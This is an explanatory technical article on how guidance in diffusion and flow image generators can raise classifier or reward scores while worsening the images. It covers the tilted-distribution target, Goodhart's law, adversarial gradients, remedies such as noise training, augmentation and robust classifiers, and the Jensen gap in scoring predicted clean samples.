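# How guided generative sampling games its guidance score: good metrics, worse outputs

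## How guidance steers a generative model, and what gaming its score means

Diffusion models and flow models are generative models, which are programs that learn from examples and then produce new ones. Most current image and video generators use them, and scientists use them to propose molecules and protein structures. Guidance steers such a model while it generates. At each step, the sampler (the procedure that runs the model) works out how a number called the guidance score would change if the unfinished sample changed slightly, then nudges the sample in the direction that raises the score. The score may be a classifier's confidence that a picture shows a dog, or a network's prediction of how much people will like the picture. It may also be an error that the sampler tries to lower, such as the amount by which a simulated flow of water violates the equations of fluid mechanics.

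Guidance often does what its users want, but it also often produces samples with excellent guidance scores that look or work worse than the same model's unguided samples. Many papers call this reward hacking or reward over-optimisation. Score gaming is a broader name, since classifiers and physical equations are not always described as rewards. It means raising the guidance score in ways that do not improve, or that damage, what people meant the score to measure.

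*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) sorts current guidance methods into two groups. Extrapolation guidance, mainly classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Reward guidance pushes samples toward a high value from a model of human preference. Both use the same few equations.

### From noise to a sample

To a generative model, an image is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Training starts by spoiling real examples. Take a finished sample x_1, draw random Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

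x_t = a_t x_1 + s_t ε

As time t runs from 0 to 1, the weight a_t rises from 0 to 1 and s_t falls from 1 to 0, so t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the finished sample. Holderrieth and Erives (2026) use this direction in their MIT course notes, *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*. Much of the diffusion literature uses the opposite direction, including *The Principles of Diffusion Models* by Lai, Song and colleagues (2025). A popular choice of weights, used in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, is a_t = t and s_t = 1 − t, which gives a straight path from the noise to the data.

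At every t, the noisy data have a probability density p_t. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_t(x_t), is called the score function. At each point, it is a vector pointing in the direction in which the density increases fastest. The score function is a different quantity from the guidance score.

A network can learn the score function by ordinary regression. If x_1 is known, the corresponding gradient is simply −(x_t − a_t x_1)/s_t², which equals −ε/s_t. So a network that learns to predict the noise in x_t, with squared error as its loss, ends up with the average of this quantity over all the finished samples that could lie behind x_t, and that average is the score function. Write x̂_1 for the average of those finished samples. Then ∇ log p_t(x_t) = −(x_t − a_t x̂_1)/s_t², and solving for x̂_1 gives

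x̂_1(x_t) = (x_t + s_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / a_t

This is Tweedie's formula, and x̂_1 is the predicted clean sample, or posterior mean. Because it averages plausible samples, it need not be plausible itself. For photographs, the prediction early in generation is a blur. If the data consist of only −1 and +1, equally common, the formula gives x̂_1 = tanh(a_t x_t / s_t²), which is close to 0 early in generation, although 0 never occurs in the data.

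Flow models learn a velocity u_t(x_t) instead, which on the straight-line path is the average of x_1 − ε given x_t. The two kinds of model hold the same information. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) derives the conversion for the straight-line path:

∇ log p_t(x_t) = (t u_t(x_t) − x_t) / (1 − t)

The predicted clean sample is then x_t + (1 − t) u_t(x_t), the point the sample would reach at t = 1 if its velocity stayed constant.

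The sampler turns noise into data by drawing x_0 at random and repeating a small step, x_{t+h} = x_t + h u_t(x_t), until t = 1. We call each x_t before the last an intermediate state. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step and compensate by adding a multiple of the score function. Holderrieth and Erives prove that this leaves the distribution at each time unchanged if the model is perfect. The base model is the pretrained model run without added guidance.

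### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Now let c be a condition, such as the label "dog". To generate dogs, the sampler needs the score function of noisy dog pictures and not of noisy pictures in general. Bayes' rule relates the two densities:

p_t(x_t | c) = p_t(x_t) p_t(c | x_t) / p(c)

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x_t. The term p(c) does not depend on x_t and drops out:

∇ log p_t(x_t | c) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p_t(c | x_t)

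Guidance adds a gradient to the base model's score function, pointing toward states that are more likely to end as a dog. Classifier guidance, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced in 2021, computes this gradient with a classifier trained on noisy images and multiplies it by a guidance scale ω. At ω = 1, the sum is exactly the score function given by Bayes' rule. Practitioners set ω higher because images made at ω = 1 often fit their prompts poorly, which Holderrieth and Erives attribute to imperfectly trained models and badly captioned data.

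Training a classifier on noisy images is a nuisance, since the networks that people can download expect clean ones. So-called training-free guidance gets round this by feeding the predicted clean sample x̂_1 to an ordinary network. The substitution has a price, which Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, make explicit. If ℓ is the loss that the network assigns to a finished sample, the exact guidance term is the gradient of

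log E[ exp(−ℓ(x_1)) | x_t ]

where E averages over every finished sample that x_t could become. Training-free guidance uses the gradient of −ℓ(x̂_1), the loss of one average sample. The average of a function is in general not the function of the average, and the difference is the Jensen gap. A separate danger is the adversarial gradient, a direction that sharply changes a network's output without changing the picture in the way the output should track.

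Classifier-free guidance (CFG) needs no classifier at all. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows that ∇ log p_t(c | x_t) is the conditional score function minus the unconditional one. Putting this into the guided sum gives the CFG update:

guided prediction = unconditional prediction + ω × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

The same formula applies whether the network predicts the score function, the noise or the velocity, because each is a linear function of the others. At ω = 0 the condition has no effect, at ω = 1 the result is the conditional model, and above 1 the update extrapolates beyond that model. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network for both predictions by replacing the condition with a blank token in a random subset of the training examples, typically one in ten. Their scale w is ω − 1, so w = 3 in their paper is ω = 4 here.

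Ho and Salimans developed CFG partly because they suspected that classifier guidance might be gaming its metrics. A step along a classifier's gradient looks much like an attack on that classifier, and the usual image metrics also rely on a classifier, so they asked whether classifier guidance improved those metrics only for that reason. CFG has no outside classifier to attack, and with real networks, the difference between its two predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier. But this does not make large values of ω correct. Holderrieth and Erives call CFG a heuristic justified mainly by its results, and add that nearly all AI-generated images and videos rely on a scale of 4 or more.

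### The tilted distribution

A condition is only one thing to steer by. Let r(x) be any reward for a finished sample. Most reward guidance has a stated target, the tilted distribution:

p_tilt(x) = p_1(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

Here p_1 is the distribution of the base model's finished samples, λ sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If r(x) is log p(c | x) and λ = 1, the tilted distribution is the conditional distribution from Bayes' rule.

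Suppose a base model, asked for a street in winter, produces a grey street nine times in ten and a blue street at dusk one time in ten, and the reward is 0 for grey and 1 for blue. The tilt raises the share of blue streets from 10% to 23% with λ = 1, to 69% with λ = 3, and to 94% with λ = 5. A picture that the base model never makes has a probability of zero at any λ.

The exponential form looks arbitrary, but it follows from a trade between reward and closeness to the base model. The usual measure of closeness is the KL distance: KL(q ‖ p) is the average, over samples from q, of log(q/p). It is zero when q and p are the same and otherwise positive. Suppose one may choose any distribution q, gains its expected reward, and pays 1/λ for each unit of KL distance from the base model. The quantity to maximise is

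E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p_1)

Now write out the KL distance from q to the tilted distribution, using log p_tilt = log p_1 + λ r − log Z:

KL(q ‖ p_tilt) = KL(q ‖ p_1) − λ E_q[r(x)] + log Z

Dividing by λ and rearranging turns the quantity to maximise into (log Z − KL(q ‖ p_tilt)) / λ. Only the KL term depends on q, and it cannot be negative, so the best choice is q = p_tilt. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) proves the same result by maximising over the ratio q/p_1 at each point. Therefore, no distribution at the same KL distance from the base model as p_tilt has a higher expected reward.

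Sampling from it is harder than defining it. If one mixes tilted samples with noise as before, the noisy density is p_t(x_t) h_t(x_t) / Z, where

h_t(x_t) = E[ exp(λ r(x_1)) | x_t ]

The exact guidance term is therefore ∇ log h_t(x_t). Computing h_t means averaging over all the finished samples an intermediate state might become, which is not feasible for images. Practical methods instead use a plug-in estimate, which averages over one or a few guessed finished samples. Dandapanthula and Boffi note that the number is usually small because each guess requires computation.

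### Where guidance can act

One way to use a guidance score is to follow its gradient at each step. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, also covers methods that search for better starting noise. It notes that many reward-guided methods need no gradient, so they work even when the score's inner workings are hidden. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N finished samples, and an intermediate approach, which runs several samples in parallel and copies the promising ones partway through, dropping the rest.

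| Where guidance acts | What the sampler does | What it requires of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate state x_t | Adds the gradient of a score computed on x_t itself | A gradient, and reliable values on noisy inputs |
| Predicted clean sample x̂_1 | Computes the score on x̂_1, then shifts x̂_1 or carries the gradient back through the model to x_t | A gradient, and sensible values on averaged guesses |
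| Starting noise x_0 | Searches for noise that the base model turns into a high-scoring sample | Values only for random search; a gradient for gradient ascent |
| Finished samples | Generates N samples and keeps the best | Values only |

Where the gradient is taken matters even when the score stays the same. In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) study data that lie in a thin flat slice of a much larger space, a simplified model of the regularities in real images. For a linear score, they prove that a gradient taken directly at the noisy state can push the finished sample out of the slice. A gradient backpropagated through the model's prediction, x̂_1, stays inside the slice because that prediction varies only along it. The proof covers flat slices and an exact score function, so for real images it explains a tendency but is not a guarantee.

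### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers start using it to control the economy. The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this later wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

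Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the law into several mechanisms, of which three bear on guidance:

- Regressional: a measure is the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into unusual regions where the measure and the goal no longer go together as they did in ordinary cases.
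- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure and so destroys its link to the goal.

The regressional kind is mild when the errors are well behaved. For example, if the goal and the error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, samples with a measured value of m have an average true value of m/2, so raising the measure still raises the goal, at half the rate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak where over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong where it is harmful, and prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. Long-tailed errors favour the harmful case. Neural networks are likely to make such errors on inputs far from their training data, so the extremal variant is the most natural description of much score gaming.

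The term "adversarial" fits a sampler only loosely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it only for a system that actively manipulates the measure. A sampler has no goal of its own, even when it follows an adversarial gradient.

### A fair trade, a missed target and a poor score

Papers use "reward hacking" for quite different events, which the winter street example helps to distinguish. Suppose the reward is now blueness, the mean of the blue channel minus the means of red and green. This is one of the rewards Dandapanthula and Boffi test.

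A sampler that draws exactly from the tilted distribution returns mostly streets at dusk. The pictures are less varied, so a metric that penalises lost variety will get worse, but the base model could still have made every one of them. The user has traded variety for reward at a rate set by λ. This is not gaming, because the sampler is drawing from the intended distribution, though the user may well regret the choice of λ.

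Suppose the sampler instead returns a flat blue rectangle. The base model almost never produces one, so at a moderate λ the tilted distribution gives it very little probability, and the sampler has missed its stated target. Dandapanthula and Boffi use "reward hacking" in this sense, for samples that gain reward by losing fidelity to the learned distribution.

Lai and colleagues show that guidance of the usual form does not in general sample from the tilted distribution, even with exact score functions and perfectly accurate steps. For a classifier, the formula for h_t shows why. Tilting finished samples by p(c | x_1)^ω requires the gradient of log E[ p(c | x_1)^ω | x_t ], but scaling the classifier's gradient by ω gives ω times the gradient of log E[ p(c | x_1) | x_t ]. Apart from special cases, the two are equal only at ω = 1.

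The last possibility is that the score was a poor stand-in for what the user wanted. Perhaps the user wanted the street to feel cold and chose blueness because cold scenes are often blue. Exact sampling may then return a warm evening lit by blue neon. A more accurate sampler would not help, because it would follow the same poorly chosen score more closely.

Score gaming includes both a sampler missing its target distribution and a score being a poor stand-in for what we want. The first problem calls for a better approximation of the guidance term, and the second for a different score. In practice they make each other worse. A sampler that overshoots produces unusual images, for which a learned score is least reliable. The two problems are also hard to tell apart, because nobody can compute the tilted distribution for images and compare the samples with it. Guo and colleagues define reward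 over-optimisation as improving an objective at the cost of the structure in the data, which could describe either problem.

### The measures

Most studies of guidance rely on a handful of automatic measures:

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) is the distance between generated and real images, each set summarised by the mean and covariance of its features in the Inception image classifier; lower is better.
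- Inception Score is high when that classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes.
- CLIPScore is the similarity between an image and its prompt according to CLIP, a network that maps pictures and captions into one shared space where matching pairs lie close together.
- HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore are learned preference scores: networks that predict, from people's past choices or rankings, how well people will like an image made for a given prompt.
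- The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that estimates from CLIP's image features how beautiful people would rate a picture, without using the prompt.
- A constraint residual is the size of the error left over when a sample goes into an equation that it ought to satisfy; it is zero on the feasible set, the set of samples that satisfy the constraint.

Some papers steer a sampler with the same metrics that others use to evaluate it. Jeon and Kim, for instance, use PickScore and aesthetic scores as steering rewards, while other papers cite them as evidence of quality. A metric is held out only if neither it nor a closely related metric was used for steering. Closely related metrics are common. CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor both depend on CLIP's image features, so an image that distorts those features can make both scores misleading.

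## Guidance networks that can be satisfied by the wrong image

Many guidance scores come from a neural network that was trained on clean, finished photographs. Such a network can label almost every real picture correctly and still respond strongly to changes that nobody would notice, because many tiny changes add up. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers, usually scaled from −1 to 1. Near some image, a classifier's log odds for "goldfinch" might change by 0.01 for each unit of change in any one number. Shifting every number by 0.01, little more than one of a screen's 256 brightness levels, with the sign of each shift chosen to raise the log odds, would then raise them by 49,152 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 4.9. That is enough to increase the probability of a goldfinch from 1% to 58%. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and would typically move the log odds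 by only 0.02.

The classifier's gradient gives the right sign for each change to the image. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack on classifiers, takes repeated small steps along the gradient until the label flips, while keeping the total change small. A guided sampler also steps along a classifier's gradient, often 50 to 250 times. The base model's updates counteract this by pulling the sample toward plausible images, but few steps remain to remove a pattern that guidance adds near the end.

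The weakness persists in newer classifiers. *SPOOF* (2025) repeats a 2015 experiment that evolved unrecognisable images until a classifier labelled them with high confidence. Among the current networks tested, the transformer ViT-B/16 took far fewer attempts to fool than the convolutional networks did. Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class gave only partial resistance.

### Accurate outputs, wrong gradients

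Training adjusts a classifier's outputs on the training images, but guidance uses its gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) reproduces a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, stay the same.

A more recent construction shows how large the mismatch can get. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, start from the true label probability p and add a fine ripple along one coordinate z of the input:

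p̂ = p × (1 + δ sin(nz))

The ripple changes the probability by at most a fraction δ, but changes the slope by an amount proportional to nδ. With δ = 1/n, the ripple gets smaller as n grows, but the slope error stays the same. In a 50-dimensional test, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the KL distance between true and predicted labels from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. With δ = 1/√n, the KL distance fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, while the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300.

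Nobody trains a classifier to have such ripples, so this proves only that a low training loss does not guarantee accurate gradients. Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is as smooth as the true label probabilities of noisy data, a KL distance of ε² keeps the squared gradient error below roughly dε/s², where d is the number of dimensions and s is the size of the noise. Cutting the KL distance a hundredfold therefore cuts this bound only tenfold, and they show that no better rate is possible in general. The bound is also a hundred times larger at s = 0.1 than at s = 1. They warn that some of their conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

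### The failed indigo bird

In an early analysis of what this means for training-free guidance, Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, following the gradient lowers the guidance loss once sampling is far enough along. The proof does not establish whether the image improves.

To test this, they steered a diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" with ResNet-50, a common image classifier trained on clean photographs. They plotted the classifier's loss at every step and, for reference, its loss on 100 real indigo bird photographs. In both runs they show, the loss fluctuated early on, then fell quickly to a low level. Only one run produced an indigo bird, so the loss did not distinguish success from failure.

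Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to adversarial gradients. Two runs cannot establish that, but a second experiment tests the gradients directly. They started from a random background and took 1,000 steps along a classifier's gradient, without a diffusion model, for the classes "cock" and "goldfinch". An off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. A classifier trained on noisy images produced pictures that resembled the target bird, and one trained to resist attacks produced more vivid ones. The results were judged by eye and cover only two classes. Still, because no diffusion model was involved, the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the classifiers.

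### Training on noisy images

Shen and colleagues explain the advantage of noise-trained classifiers with a proposition about averaging. Take a loss ℓ whose size never exceeds C, and average it over Gaussian noise of size s:

ℓ̂(x) = E[ ℓ(x + sε) ]

However jagged ℓ is, ℓ̂ is Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. The gradient of ℓ̂ is E[ℓ(x + sε) ε] / s. Along any single direction, ε is a standard normal variable, whose average absolute value is √(2/π). The slope therefore cannot exceed

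C √(2/(π s²)) ≈ 0.80 C / s

With C = 1, the limit is 0.80 at s = 1 and 7.98 at s = 0.1. On the straight-line path, those noise levels occur at t = 0 and t = 0.9. The limit grows without bound as t approaches 1, so the protection disappears when the sampler is settling the picture's fine detail. The gradient can also change direction faster as s falls. The paper's proof shows that its rate of change is at most 2C/s², which is 2 at s = 1 and 200 at s = 0.1, although the proposition gives the bound as 2C/s.

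Even the early limit is loose. At s = 1, changing the averaged loss by 0.5 requires a move of at least 0.63. Spread evenly over the 49,152 numbers of a small image, that is 0.003 each, less than half a brightness level. The proposition also assumes a bounded loss and an exact average, but cross-entropy is unbounded, and a noise-trained classifier is a single network that only approximates the average. The proposition explains why noise helps but does not rule out invisible attacks.

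Kawar and colleagues report that guidance from a noise-trained classifier roughly halved FID on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, from 5.91 to 2.97. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network twice to recognise female faces, once on clean images and once on noisy ones. The clean-trained version fell to chance accuracy before the noising process was a quarter complete. When they used it to guide sampling directly on intermediate states, it pushed those states so far off course that the sampler produced no usable images.

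Giving the clean-trained network the predicted clean sample x̂_1 restored most of its accuracy and made its gradients steadier, though not as steady as those of the noise-trained network. The substitution also introduces errors, one of which can amplify a bad gradient early in sampling. On the straight-line path, a base model that predicts noise obtains x̂_1 by subtracting the predicted noise and dividing by t, so at t = 0.01 an error in the predicted noise grows 99-fold. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) estimates that the risk of an adversarial gradient at that point is about 10,000 times higher than for a model that predicts the clean sample directly. This estimate is based on theoretical bounds and the assumption that the networks are equally sensitive to their inputs, not on measured failure rates.

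### Averaging and clipping the gradient

Since averaging over noise smooths a loss, one could add noise to x̂_1 many times and average the gradients. In an image with tens of thousands of dimensions, this would take an impractical number of copies. Shen and colleagues use random augmentation instead. At each step they:

1. compute the predicted clean sample x̂_1;
2. make several altered copies by shifting, resizing, recolouring or cutting out patches;
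3. compute the guidance loss on every copy;
4. average the gradients and use the result to steer the sampler.

Shifting an image slightly leaves a bird recognisable but is likely to disrupt the effect of a fine pattern tuned to exact pixel positions. With ten augmentations, the 1,000-step images guided by ResNet-50 began to show the target's colour and shape. The augmentations add little time because the guiding network is much lighter than the diffusion model. A step took 0.571 seconds with ten augmentations and 0.541 without.

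The full method also improved guided samples. Compared with FreeDoM, the earlier method it builds on, it lowered FID for sketch-guided faces from 52.18 to 41.26 and the distance from the requested sketch from 34.21 to 30.41. For text guidance on ImageNet, it raised CLIPScore from 25.9 to 27.7, using one version of CLIP for guidance and a larger one for scoring. However, the full method also adapts the size of each guidance step, and these comparisons never test augmentation alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from augmentation.

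Vaeth and colleagues instead average the guidance direction over time, keeping 99% of the previous direction at each step and adding 1% of the new one, which damps sudden reversals. With this averaging and x̂_1 as the input, guidance from the clean-trained classifier gave an FID of 13.9 against real images of the target class, better than guidance from the noise-trained one. On a synthetic set of sports balls, the share of samples classified as the requested baseball rose from 30% to 91%. However, the same classifier both guided and classified these samples, so an adversarial image would also pass this test. The FID results are better evidence because they come from a different network.

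*ExpertGen* (Shi and Fu, 2025) limits the damage from a bad gradient by clipping every component to a narrow range. It also uses a base model whose early predictions are already sharp, so the guiding network receives more realistic faces. With the image generator SDXL, clipping raised the share of faces with the requested attribute from 70% to 85%, and a separate face-quality score from 4.00 to 4.98. Text prompts alone gave 72% and 4.99, so guidance without clipping had lowered face quality without making the requested attribute more common.

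They then checked whether the samples had merely fooled the guiding network. Faces steered toward a person's identity had a similarity of 0.594 when measured by that network, and 0.473 and 0.516 when measured by two others. With text prompts, the similarity was 0.02 or less on all three. Most of the improvement therefore carries over to networks that were not used for steering. The lower values on those networks may reflect some fitting to the guiding network, although similarity scales can differ between networks.

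### Robust classifiers and flatter rewards

Adversarial training constrains the classifier's gradient during training. Kawar and colleagues take a noisy training image, let an attack alter it by a distance of up to 0.5, and stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. They then train the classifier to label the altered image correctly. Because the attack uses the classifier's gradient, the loss now depends on that gradient, and training can no longer leave it arbitrary.

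The robust classifier improved on an ordinary one that was already trained on noisy images. FID fell only from 2.97 to 2.85, but precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Recall, which measures how much of the real variety the samples cover, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. In a survey with 5,018 answers on 200 pairs of images, people chose the robust classifier's picture 40.4% of the time and the ordinary one's 32.4%, with the rest undecided. The gains were modest, and the ordinary classifier sometimes gave better lighting and focus. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains its guiding classifier in much the same way as the robust one.

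Robust training is harder for preference scores, which need large networks and many human ratings. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the reward network as it is and use the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each image. To approximate it, they take one step of length ρ against the gradient:

r_flat(x) ≈ r( x − ρ ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

A narrow spike in the reward loses most of its value under this rule, while a broad plateau keeps it. The drop from r to r_flat also measures sharpness. During fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharper rewards correlated with lower PickScores (−0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). All three quantities shift during training, so the correlations are weak evidence that sharpness caused the lower scores.

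The intervention provides more convincing evidence. The fine-tuning method AlignProp raised HPSv2 from 23.57 to 24.93, but PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With the flattened reward, both scores rose, HPSv2 to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. These results come from fine-tuning rather than guidance during sampling, but both follow the gradient of the same kind of reward network. Only 17 people took part in the human evaluation.

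### Calibration during sampling

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence should belong to the stated class. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) grouped predictions by confidence at each sampling step and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Over all 250 steps, this gap was 0.51 for a noise-trained classifier and 0.35 for an off-the-shelf ResNet. The noise-trained classifier was better calibrated only in the last 50 steps, when little noise remained.

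This seems to conflict with the analysis by Shen and colleagues, in which noise training helps most when there is a lot of noise. Both findings can be true because they measure different things. A classifier that outputs 50% for every image is perfectly smooth but gives no useful guidance. The rippled classifier built by Sahu and colleagues is almost perfectly calibrated but has the wrong gradient. Calibration helps only when the classifier is also smooth, and the theorem by Ma and colleagues requires both.

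They made ResNet smoother by replacing its activation function, ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version called Softplus. The calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.07 and FID from 7.17 to 6.61, on 10,000 images. Further changes to the direction and timing of guidance gave larger gains. The full recipe beat the noise-trained classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images:

| Guidance on ImageNet, 128 × 128 | FID | Reported by |
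|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | Both papers |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | Both papers |
| Noise-trained, adversarially robust classifier | 2.85 | Kawar and colleagues |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.43 | Ma and colleagues |
| Off-the-shelf ResNet-50, full recipe | 2.36 | Ma and colleagues |
| Off-the-shelf ResNet-101, full recipe | 2.19 | Ma and colleagues |

So a network trained on clean images can provide some useful guidance. But the base model here already received the class label, which makes the task easier than steering an unconditional model toward an indigo bird. Ho and Salimans's suspicion about classifier-based metrics also applies to these FIDs, and Ma and colleagues report no human ratings that could resolve it.

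### Gaming without adversarial gradients

None of these remedies is complete. Shen and colleagues themselves write that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes images that collapse into high-frequency artefacts when an optimiser follows PickScore's gradient for 30 steps.

Guidance can still add unwanted features after the fine noise is removed. *NatADiff* (2025) uses guided diffusion to deliberately create images that fool classifiers. Augmentation weakens the pixel-level attack, but the sampler then adds meaningful features of the wrong class, which can also fool the classifier. Shi and Fu found that guidance toward "blonde hair" often turned faces female. The gradient reflected a real correlation in the training data, which smoothing would not remove.

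Image generators can game a reward without using its gradients. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that generators trained with reinforcement learning, which uses only the reward's value, produce high-scoring, unrealistic images full of artefacts across a wide range of rewards. Some researchers had proposed this kind of training partly because they thought it might make the reward harder to game.

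Simple formulas have no hidden weak spots of this kind, but they can still be gamed. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues used the squared distance between a walking figure's final position and a target as the loss. One guidance method applied the gradient only to the last frame, so it could move the final pose without changing the walk that led to it. That method also missed the target, so it is more an example of a shortcut than of a gamed score. *MIRA* (2025) reports that optimising the starting noise for a reward often gives high-contrast, over-saturated pictures. Contrast and saturation are simple, visible properties, although the rewards were learned networks.

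The clearest example is a guidance score that measures brightness by averaging all the numbers in an image. Its gradient is the same for every image and pushes the sampler to brighten every pixel equally. For a 128 × 128 image, the score's Lipschitz constant is 1/√49,152, or 0.0045, far below the limit of 0.80 that averaging over noise of size 1 guarantees. Averaging over noise doesn't change this score, and the flattening used by Kim and Sim only subtracts a constant, so neither changes the gradient. Yet a large enough guidance scale will still turn the picture white. The gradient is correct, and the problems are the size of the guidance scale and the choice of brightness as a goal.

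## Scoring a guess of the finished sample

A guidance score can have an accurate gradient and still steer the sampler wrong, because the score is meant for the finished sample, which does not exist yet at each step. Exact guidance toward the tilted distribution follows the gradient of log h_t(x_t), where h_t(x_t) is the average of exp(λ r) over every finished sample that the intermediate state x_t could become. Practical methods replace this average with a plug-in estimate. Some average exp(λ r) over k random finished samples compatible with x_t. Others, including most training-free guidance, use only exp(λ r(x̂_1)), where x̂_1 is the predicted clean sample. Both estimates take little compute, but both can make guidance far too strong, even when the reward is a simple formula and the base model is perfect.

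### The Jensen gap

*Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) gives a bound on the Jensen gap, E[f(x)] − f(E[x]), for a function f of a random quantity x. If the slope of f changes at a rate of at most L, the gap is at most L/2 times the total variance of x. The gap is therefore small when f is nearly linear or when the values of x lie close together.

When the data consist of only −1 and +1, as before, a state x_t that could become either with equal probability has a predicted clean sample of 0. If the reward is −x², both possible outcomes have a reward of −1, but the prediction has a reward of 0, the highest possible. The Jensen gap is −1, the largest magnitude the bound allows, since L = 2 and the variance is 1.

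This error changes the guidance term, which should be zero everywhere because both outcomes earn the same reward. Guidance computed on x̂_1 is zero only where x̂_1 is 0. Elsewhere, it pushes the state back toward the point where the two outcomes are equally likely. This raises the score of the guess from nearly −1 to 0, but every finished sample the base model can produce still earns −1.

Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, derives the error in the gradient for any reward. On the straight-line path, the gradient of the average reward is

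∇ E[ r(x_1) | x_t ] = t/(1 − t)² × Cov[ x_1, r(x_1) | x_t ]

where Cov is the covariance over the possible finished samples. Scoring x̂_1 gives the same expression with r replaced by its tangent at x̂_1. So the error comes from the part of the reward that curves over the range of possible outcomes. For a smooth reward, it vanishes near the end of generation, when that range is narrow. It can be large early on, when x_t could still become very different samples.

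For a linear reward, this error is zero at every step. But Kim's formula concerns the average of r, while exact guidance uses the average of exp(λ r), which is nonlinear even when r is linear. For the same two outcomes with the reward r(x) = x, the slope of log h_t with respect to x̂_1 at the undecided point is tanh(λ), while the plug-in slope is λ. These slopes are 0.76 and 1 at λ = 1. At λ = 5, they are 1.00 and 5, so the plug-in guidance is five times too strong.

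### A Gaussian example

Dandapanthula and Boffi work out what this does to finished samples in a case where every quantity has a formula. The data follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, and the reward is r(x) = −|x − a|², which is highest at a target point a. Let m be the predicted clean sample and w the variance of the finished samples that x_t could become. Averaging exp(λ r) over them gives, up to a factor that does not depend on m,

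exp( −λ |m − a|² / (1 + 2λw) )

The gradient from a single random guess varies from step to step, but the randomness averages out when the steps are small. The resulting guidance is the same as from exp(−λ |m − a|²), without the divisor. So in this example, a random guess gives the same guidance as the predicted clean sample, and it is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λw. With λ = v = 1, the factor is 3 at t = 0, 2 at t = 0.5 and 1 at t = 1.

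The effect on the finished samples depends only on κ = λv. Exact guidance moves their mean a fraction 2κ/(1 + 2κ) of the way from μ to a, and divides their variance by 1 + 2κ. One-guess guidance moves the mean a fraction

√(πκ) e^(−κ) erfi(√κ)

of the way and multiplies the variance by e^(−2κ). Here erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(s²) from 0 to z.

| κ | Distance moved, exact | Distance moved, one guess | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one guess |
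|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

At κ = 1, the one-guess samples cluster tightly around a point beyond the target a. They overshoot because the predicted clean sample is an average, which lies closer to μ than the point where the sampler is heading. With v = 1 and t = 0.5, a sampler whose predicted clean sample is exactly at a would, without further guidance, finish 41% farther from μ than a is. Strong early guidance moves the prediction onto the target too soon, and later guidance only partly corrects the overshoot.

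A related method, flow map reward guidance, scores the point that the unguided sampler would reach. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that it never overshoots, but it narrows the samples even more. With λ = v = 1, it moves the mean 96% of the way and leaves 0.2% of the variance.

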